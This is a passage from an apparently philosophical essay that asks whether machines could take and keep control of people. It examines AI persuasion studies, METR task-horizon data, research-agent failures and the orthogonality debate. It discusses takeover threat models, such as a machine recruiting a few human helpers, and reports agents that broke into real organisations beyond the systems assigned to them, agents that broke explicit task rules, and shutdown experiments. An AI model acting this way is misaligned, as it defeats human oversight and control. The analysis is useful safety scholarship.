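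Whether a less intelligent machine could control people depends on what powers people keep when they delegate to it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not a loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the machine, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Suppose a port lets a program schedule its ships. In the first year, the old schedulers could take over again the next morning. Twenty years later, they have retired, and the port has grown so busy that nobody could schedule it by hand. People can still switch the program off, but doing so would close the port for months.

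Even this is only dependence. People also depend on the electricity grid, but it doesn't control them, because engineers can change how it runs. The port would lose control only if it could neither do without the program nor change what it did, for example because nobody understood the program well enough to change it safely. That can happen even if the program isn't intelligent. A bank can end up in a similar position with old software it dares not change, though with enough money and patience it can usually replace the software eventually.

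In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this treat technology as the only actor. In his reading, every feedback loop in the scenario strengthens the slide towards disempowerment, as if people would never organise, resist or fight. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause great upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a sound bank can fail because customers expect it to and withdraw their money. This is what he means by a "social singularity".

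Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also believe that people can still intervene, and suggest measures such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They and Jedlička therefore disagree about how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth, unopposed decline, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win, and he expects events to branch in ways that nobody can predict from current trends.

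His objection does not support the necessity premise, because it relies on what people will do and would apply equally to machines with minds. If people keep control because they fight for it, believing that machines could never take it might make them less likely to fight.

### Talking people into helping

Landgrebe and Smith argue that an AI that set off a Singularity would at first need people's help, so it would have to communicate with them persuasively (D2). They also argue that only an AGI could achieve the complex goals involved (D3). Since they hold that machines will never master conversation, they have a reason to think no machine could take this route.

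*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI systems are in conversation, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, then exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI system that tried to change their mind. The researchers did not tell participants which it was. After the conversation, which typically took 14 minutes and six exchanges, the participant rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

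All the human persuaders except the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them. The canvassers came from a fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

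| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

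During the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have written in their place, but they did not become measurably more persuasive. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Whether the claims were true made little difference. This is an example of what Wiener described,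 a machine surpassing people at a task without being cleverer at it. But even the slowed-down AI did as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

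These results challenge D3. If the systems in the experiments are not AGIs, as Landgrebe and Smith would insist, then a machine can change people's minds better than expert human persuaders without being an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that D3 is about a series of highly complex goals, and that getting somebody to move a slider or give away 21 pence is a very simple goal. But D3 then depends on what it takes to plan and carry out a long project, since the persuasion that D2 calls for no longer looks out of reach.

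Winning one argument is much easier than directing people over time. The researchers chose the goal and wrote the AI's instructions, and the participants had agreed to take part and were paid to stay. They were talking to strangers, whereas in ordinary life people can ask a friend or a colleague what they think. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. People who return to their old opinions within months are not under anybody's control. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

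A machine that needed help might not have to persuade most people, however, or for long. If each person it asks has a probability *p* of agreeing, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *N* people agrees is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is only 1% and 300 people are asked, the chance that at least one agrees is about 95%. These figures are invented, and the experiments don't show how many people would agree to something dangerous. The other 297 or so would also have heard the request, and some would presumably report it. Still, finding a few helpers is much easier than keeping a whole population persuaded, and D2 requires only help.

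The more immediate risk of control comes from the people who own the systems. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasive AI could give more power to whoever can afford to use it, or to the companies that decide which positions their models argue for. Participants could also barely tell when a persuader was making things up. If a company or government used persuasive AI to keep itself in power, people would have lost control to other people, which would not refute the necessity premise.

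### When lack of understanding adds to the danger

Some writers see machines' lack of understanding as a reason to worry more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought little of the Singularity, argued in a 2015 essay that the real danger was people giving clueless machines authority far beyond the machines' competence. Each step makes sense at the time. People use a calculator because it is more reliable than pencil and paper, and a navigation device because it finds the way better than they can. A doctor may come to rely on a diagnostic program for the same reason. After enough steps, a machine that cannot think may be making decisions that nobody would have given it all at once.

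Like Landgrebe and Smith, the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor expects no superintelligent ruler and regards talk of robot overlords as a distraction. She praised their book when it was first published, and they quote a 2016 passage of hers in support of their own view. In that passage, she says the more plausible danger is "software systems that aren't smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc on complex human institutions". Landgrebe and Smith advise readers to relax, but the danger Vallor describes comes from the machine's lack of intelligence.

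Machines can cause havoc without controlling people. But havoc can make a loss of control more likely if it weakens the institutions people rely on to reverse bad decisions. For example, if an automated system wrongly stops somebody's benefits, a court can order the agency to pay. But the mistake may stand for years if automated systems have also created more court cases than judges can hear.

Bishop goes furthest, denying that machines have minds and also seeing no reason why a robot without goals of its own would try to subjugate humanity unless an engineer had programmed it to. He expects existential danger instead from what he calls "Artificial Stupidity", and he is most concerned about weapons that choose when to fire.

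He doubts that such weapons could obey the laws of war, which require soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, respond proportionately and use force only when necessary. In an example he takes from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, and hold his fire. A machine might register one person running towards it and two who are armed. Here a machine that understood people would be safer than one that didn't.

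Bishop's other fear is that such machines will react to each other, as two automated booksellers did when they drove up the price of a book about flies. If one seller always asks 27% more than the other, and the other always raises its price to match, a $100 price passes $1 million after 39 rounds. Somebody has more than a month to notice if the sellers update their prices once a day, but less than a minute if they update every second. An absurd book price is harmless because nobody has to buy the book. Bishop asks what would happen if armed robots faced each other across the border between the two Koreas and a small incursion set off a similar escalation that could involve nuclear weapons. When he wrote, human operators still controlled the South Korean robots from a command centre, so the robot armies are his extrapolation.

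A nuclear war that began in this way would not be a machine takeover, because no machine would rule the survivors. Bishop's case shows that people can agree with him about everything machine minds lack and still fear for humanity's survival. It gives less support to the idea that a machine without understanding could stay in control. A machine that does not understand people will be bad at anticipating how they might try to stop it, just as KataGo could not anticipate the trick that amateurs used to beat it. Lack of understanding makes accidents more likely, but it also makes a machine easier to defeat if people decide to oppose it and still have the time and means.

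Bishop proposes keeping people involved in the machine's decisions, where the humanity gap he describes would give them an advantage. But they may not have time to use it, which is the problem Wiener raised. An operator with a minute to study the picture could probably recognise the mother and her children. But if the enemy's weapons fire within two seconds, an army that waits for its operators will be at a disadvantage, and its commanders will be under pressure to let the machines fire without waiting.

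## What is the strongest version of the argument?

Fast weapons, careless delegation and persuasive chatbots can do great harm without leaving a machine in charge. Someone who accepts all of these dangers can therefore still argue that machines will never control people. The argument must not use "intelligence" for a mind in one premise and for capability in the other. One way to avoid this is to leave human intelligence out and talk about competence:

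1. To take control from people who resist, and to keep it, a machine would need broad and reliable competence.
2. No machine will ever have broad and reliable competence.
3. So no machine will ever take control from people who resist and keep it.

"Competence" means capability in both premises. The first premise is more plausible than the necessity premise it replaces. A machine that tried to take over a country would have to obtain money and equipment, protect the computers it ran on, notice when a plan was failing, and predict how people would respond. Its opponents would look for the task it did worst, as human players did with KataGo. The second premise also becomes easier to defend, because machines could be good at almost everything and still lack one essential skill.

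Small failure rates add up over a long struggle. If taking control required ten stages and a machine had an 80% chance of success at each, it would get through all ten only about 11% of the time. Keeping control is hard too, since a ruler with a 99% chance of surviving each month has about a 55% chance of lasting five years.

The conclusion is narrower than the original one, since it does not cover people who give up control gradually without resisting.

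### How reliably machines finish long tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how the success of AI agents depends on the length of the task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

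*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is called the model's "50% time horizon". The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by the time a person needs for it, not by how long the model works on it.

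Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, according to an analysis METR (2026) published in March. On the same tasks, its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. (METR gives 1 hour 16 minutes, after a correction that raised the figure by 9%.) Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the horizon to about a tenth. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 90% horizon would be about 18 minutes.

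These figures are rough. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. Even if both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be more than three times its 80% horizon.

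A machine could make up for some failures by trying again. If failures were random and did no lasting damage, allowing a second attempt at each stage would raise the chance of passing it from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing ten stages from 11% to about 66%. But METR's results suggest that many failures are not random, and trying again does not help a machine that lacks a necessary skill. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

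METR's tasks also make machines look more reliable than they would be in most jobs. Each task is self-contained and has a clear measure of success that a computer can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole. The people METR timed for comparison were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

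### Research that the original authors rejected

Taking control of a society would be an open-ended project, and no computer could check whether each step was right. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two open-ended research projects, the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would any conference submission.

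The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, then tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings.

Some of the agents' other failures would be serious for a machine trying to outwit people. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. As instructed, they got reviews from other AI systems, but in dozens of rounds not one review recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the research. They finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though the papers did not meet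 their own standard. They also broke explicit rules, including the length limit.

Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Bad luck with reviewers is also unlikely to explain the results, because the graders had spent months on the same questions and were confident in their scores.

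Later models seem to have similar weaknesses. In November 2026, METR published results from a test in which models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them lead its index of overall capability.

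### Why a gap today does not mean "never"

The evidence supports the competence version well as a description of machines in 2026. But its second premise is about all future machines, and the same measurements show rapid improvement. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR says the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, it would reach 12 hours in less than 15 months, so the large gap between the two horizons would amount to a delay of just over a year.

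*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of those tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

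Progress on tidy tasks may not carry over to real work at the same speed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that the models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that machines will soon do years of work on their own. But the length was still growing, so machines could eventually reach that point.

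A defender who says "never" needs a reason why machines will always lack at least one essential skill. Without one, the second premise is only a forecast. Landgrebe and Smith's theory of complex systems would provide a reason if it were sound, but if the competence version relied on that theory, it would be open to every objection to it.

The first premise is also less secure than it looks. No ruler has all the skills needed to run a country. Rulers rely on generals, accountants and engineers, and a machine might likewise get the skills it lacks from people or other machines. A defender would have to show that the machine must have the essential skill itself. The best candidate is perhaps judging whether a plan is working, because a ruler who cannot do this will also have trouble choosing advisers. The agents in the research experiment also did this badly.

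### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Another version of the argument does not depend on machines staying incompetent. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that if a machine were intelligent enough to escape human control, it should also be able to question a harmful goal. They reconstruct the usual case for AI risk as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
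2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true if read charitably, but that the two then use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. The opposing argument therefore contains the same fallacy that threatens the reassuring one. Müller and Cannon then try using each sense consistently across both premises.

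If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals, decide that some are wrong, and act differently. Even someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see this as a poor way to spend a life. A machine that greatly exceeded people in almost every kind of thinking should be able to do the same, and anyone who denies this has to explain why it couldn't.

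If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is doubtful that the machine would escape control. A chess program finds excellent moves but has no information about anything outside the board, so its search never includes seizing a power station to win more games. For that, it would have to step outside its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant to the problem.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. A machine limited to the soldier's kind of thinking would not take over the world, and one with the general's kind could also ask which goals were worth pursuing.

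Müller and Cannon's last example is an imaginary, vastly improved AlphaGo. People who warn about AI expect it to realise that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to expect the first thought but not the second.

This is the best reason so far to think that controlling people takes something close to human intelligence. But Müller and Cannon conclude only that there is so far no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, not that people are safe, and they acknowledge that they may be mistaken. They also accept that a very capable instrumental AI could do serious and perhaps catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly.

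### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the case for AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any kind of reasoning, including reasoning about goals, that could not serve some goal.

Suppose something prompts Bostrom's paperclip-making machine to consider protecting ecosystems instead. It has not changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping the old goal will nearly always produce more, so the machine keeps it. It has reflected on its goal, as Müller and Cannon expect, and is just as dangerous as before.

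Häggström allows for unusual exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the new goal, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then switch, but only because switching led to more paperclips.

He answers the example of the Go program similarly. Being able to think about a claim is different from accepting it as true. For example, more intelligence makes someone less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program takes "better" to mean "wins more games of Go", it can understand the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them and reject it as false.

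The reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them made the agent act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but cannot rule it out, and he admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

Even a small chance that Häggström is right leaves some risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if he is right and zero if the Tall Order is true. Someone who gave the Tall Order a 30% chance would put the risk at 7%. The risk could be above zero even if the Tall Order is true, because objective morality might not favour people. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best.

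Häggström's assumption of a single, fixed goal may not hold for machines like today's language models. In the shutdown experiments, what the models did depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. A machine without a fixed goal might well change its aims after reflection, as Müller and Cannon suggest. But the new aims would not necessarily be better, since some people who reflect on their goals end up with terrible ones.

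Some evidence also counts against the claim that a machine must think like a general to step outside its frame. The AI agents that broke into real organisations during tests in 2026 went well beyond the systems they were supposed to attack. If they were only pursuing their assigned tasks by other means, a machine can leave its frame without asking whether its goal is good.

### Power instead of intelligence

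A defender can also grant that machines may become extremely intelligent but argue that intelligence alone does not give anyone control. An adviser may be much cleverer than the minister she works for, but the minister can still dismiss her. On this view, control depends on money, equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who also worked on the study of AI research agents, take this approach in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They point out that people today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power over their surroundings, because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another of these tools. They expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Meanwhile, people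 can restrict what each system may do, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Before a system makes important decisions, it should have to do well on less important ones.

A version of the argument based on power has these steps:

1. A machine can control people only if it has enough resources, access and authority.
2. It will get these only if people grant them.
3. People will not grant so much that they cannot take it back.
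4. So no machine will control people.

This version of the argument no longer depends on the premise that machines can never have human intelligence. It works equally well whether or not a machine has a mind, so nobody has to settle what machines can understand. It also explains why an AI can be brilliant at mathematics and still have no influence over an army.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gives further reasons for confidence in an interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. He also thinks new techniques will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

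### What people choose to permit

In the power version, safety depends on the third premise, which is a prediction about what people will do. It could be true for decades and then become false because a government connected an AI system to its weapons or a company stopped checking what its agents did. Competition gives governments and companies reasons to do these things. The conclusion is therefore that machines will not control people as long as people refuse to let them, which is much weaker than the claim that they never will.

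Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). They argue that AI is already spreading faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predict, because people can use it without waiting for their institutions. A hospital may need years to approve a diagnostic system, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient today. If AI spreads this way, slow approval gives less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. But the doctor still makes the decision, so fast adoption by individuals does not by itself transfer authority to AI.

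The second premise is also open to doubt, because a machine might get resources or access that nobody granted it. Swoboda and colleagues describe the usual worry that a superintelligent system could exploit unknown weaknesses in other systems and anticipate people's attempts to stop it. The agents that broke into real organisations gained no lasting control of anything, but the break-ins show that a rule about access protects people only if people can enforce it.

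Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

*G*(*t*) = *C*(AI, *t*) − *C*(control, *t*)

The first quantity is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences. The second is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, restrict and interrupt those systems. Nobody has an agreed way to measure either, so the formula cannot predict when people would lose control, but it does help show where Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics. They expect institutions to have time to increase the second quantity, while their critics expect the first to grow too fast. A widening gap would not prove that control was already inadequate, since existing safeguards might have plenty of margin, and a gap that stayed constant might already be too wide.

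The two camps are closer than this suggests. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems.

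Koçak and colleagues compared the arguments of LeCun and Yampolskiy and found that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. They disagree about how quickly machines will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects a continuing contest in which new defences counter new threats. Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure allows no second attempt, and compares permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

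Yampolskiy sets a very high standard, because people accept small risks from almost every technology. But he is right that the acceptable failure rate depends on whether people can recover from a failure. A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand is still useful, since the recipient can delete the message. If a safeguard against permanently losing control had a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, it would have a nearly 10% chance of failing within a century.
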